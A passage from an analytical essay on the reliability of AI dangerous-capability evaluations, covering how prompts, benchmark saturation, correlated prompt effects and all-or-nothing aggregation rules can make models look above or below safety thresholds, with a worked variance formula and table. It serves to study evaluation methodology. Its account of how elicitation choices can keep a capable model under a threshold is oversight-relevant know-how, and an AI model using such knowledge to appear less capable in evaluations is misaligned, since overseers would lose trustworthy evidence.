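The same is true of the virology exam, although its scores vary more. xAI reported 60% for Grok 4 through its programming interface and 71% in its web app, and a later card lists 55% for the same model. xAI doesn't explain these differences, which could come from tools, prompts or the choice of questions. All three scores are more than 30 points above the expert average of 22.1%, so the choice of score doesn't change the result of that comparison.

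Saturation makes these verdicts stable but much less useful, because developers can no longer take reassurance from low scores, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes. After Opus 4.5 crossed most of the thresholds in one set of Anthropic's AI research tasks, Anthropic said the tasks were "no longer useful as rule-out evidence".

On ProtocolQA, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 both scored 79%, exactly the human baseline that xAI lists. With the 82 questions that Meta counted, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a change of prompt template could put either model above or below the baseline. xAI also warns that such baselines probably underestimate experts who work on the specific problem. No decision appears to have depended on this comparison, because xAI had already put filters on restricted biology and chemistry questions.

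When developers replace a saturated exam with a harder one, scores return to the middle of the scale, where a prompt can change them more. If developers accept that a model has dangerous knowledge, the threshold decision depends on whether its safeguards work. Prompts can affect that too, as the results for Grok 4.1's filter show.

### Several tests with the same mistake

A developer that looks at many tests is less exposed to one bad prompt, provided that the errors are different. Suppose that the 67% model takes five exams of the same size, each with a line at 70%, and the developer judges it by its average distance from the line. If k is the number of exams and ρ is the correlation between the prompt effects on any two of them, then

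variance of the average = sampling variance / k + prompt variance × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The exams have different questions, so their sampling errors are independent. The table gives the chance that the model appears to have crossed the threshold.

| Evidence | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| One exam | 20% |
| Five exams, unrelated prompt effects | 3% |
| Five exams, correlation of 0.5 | 10% |
| Five exams, identical prompt effects | 15% |

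Using the same template for every exam could therefore remove most of the benefit of the extra exams. If the prompt effects were identical across exams, no number of exams could bring the chance of scoring on the wrong side of the line below 13%. The same figures apply to a model that is 3 points above the line but scores below it and looks safe.

In practice, prompt effects can be more or less correlated across tests, depending on their cause. The careless personality lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 14 to 19 points on MMLU and all three parts of WMDP, so an evaluator who ran all four tests with that prompt would have seen consistent but misleading results. The cheerful, talkative personality lowered DeepSeek V3's score on the cybersecurity questions by 13 points but barely affected its MMLU or WMDP biology scores. Refusals, or the lack of an instruction to reason, can also affect several tests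 at once.

Tests run by people depend less on any one prompt because each participant writes their own. The employees who judged Opus 4.5 had used it on different work in different ways, so a single bad template couldn't have skewed all their judgments. But there were only 18 of them, and they all worked for the company that made the model.

The rule for combining test results also matters. Anthropic counts its threshold on four LAB-Bench biology exams as reached only if a model matches or beats humans on all four. Opus 4.5 did so on three but fell short on the fourth, which asks about figures in scientific papers, even though it had a tool for enlarging parts of an image. Under such a rule, poor elicitation on one exam is enough to keep a capable model below the threshold. If a capable model had a 90% chance of passing each exam and the results were independent, it would pass all four about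 66% of the time.
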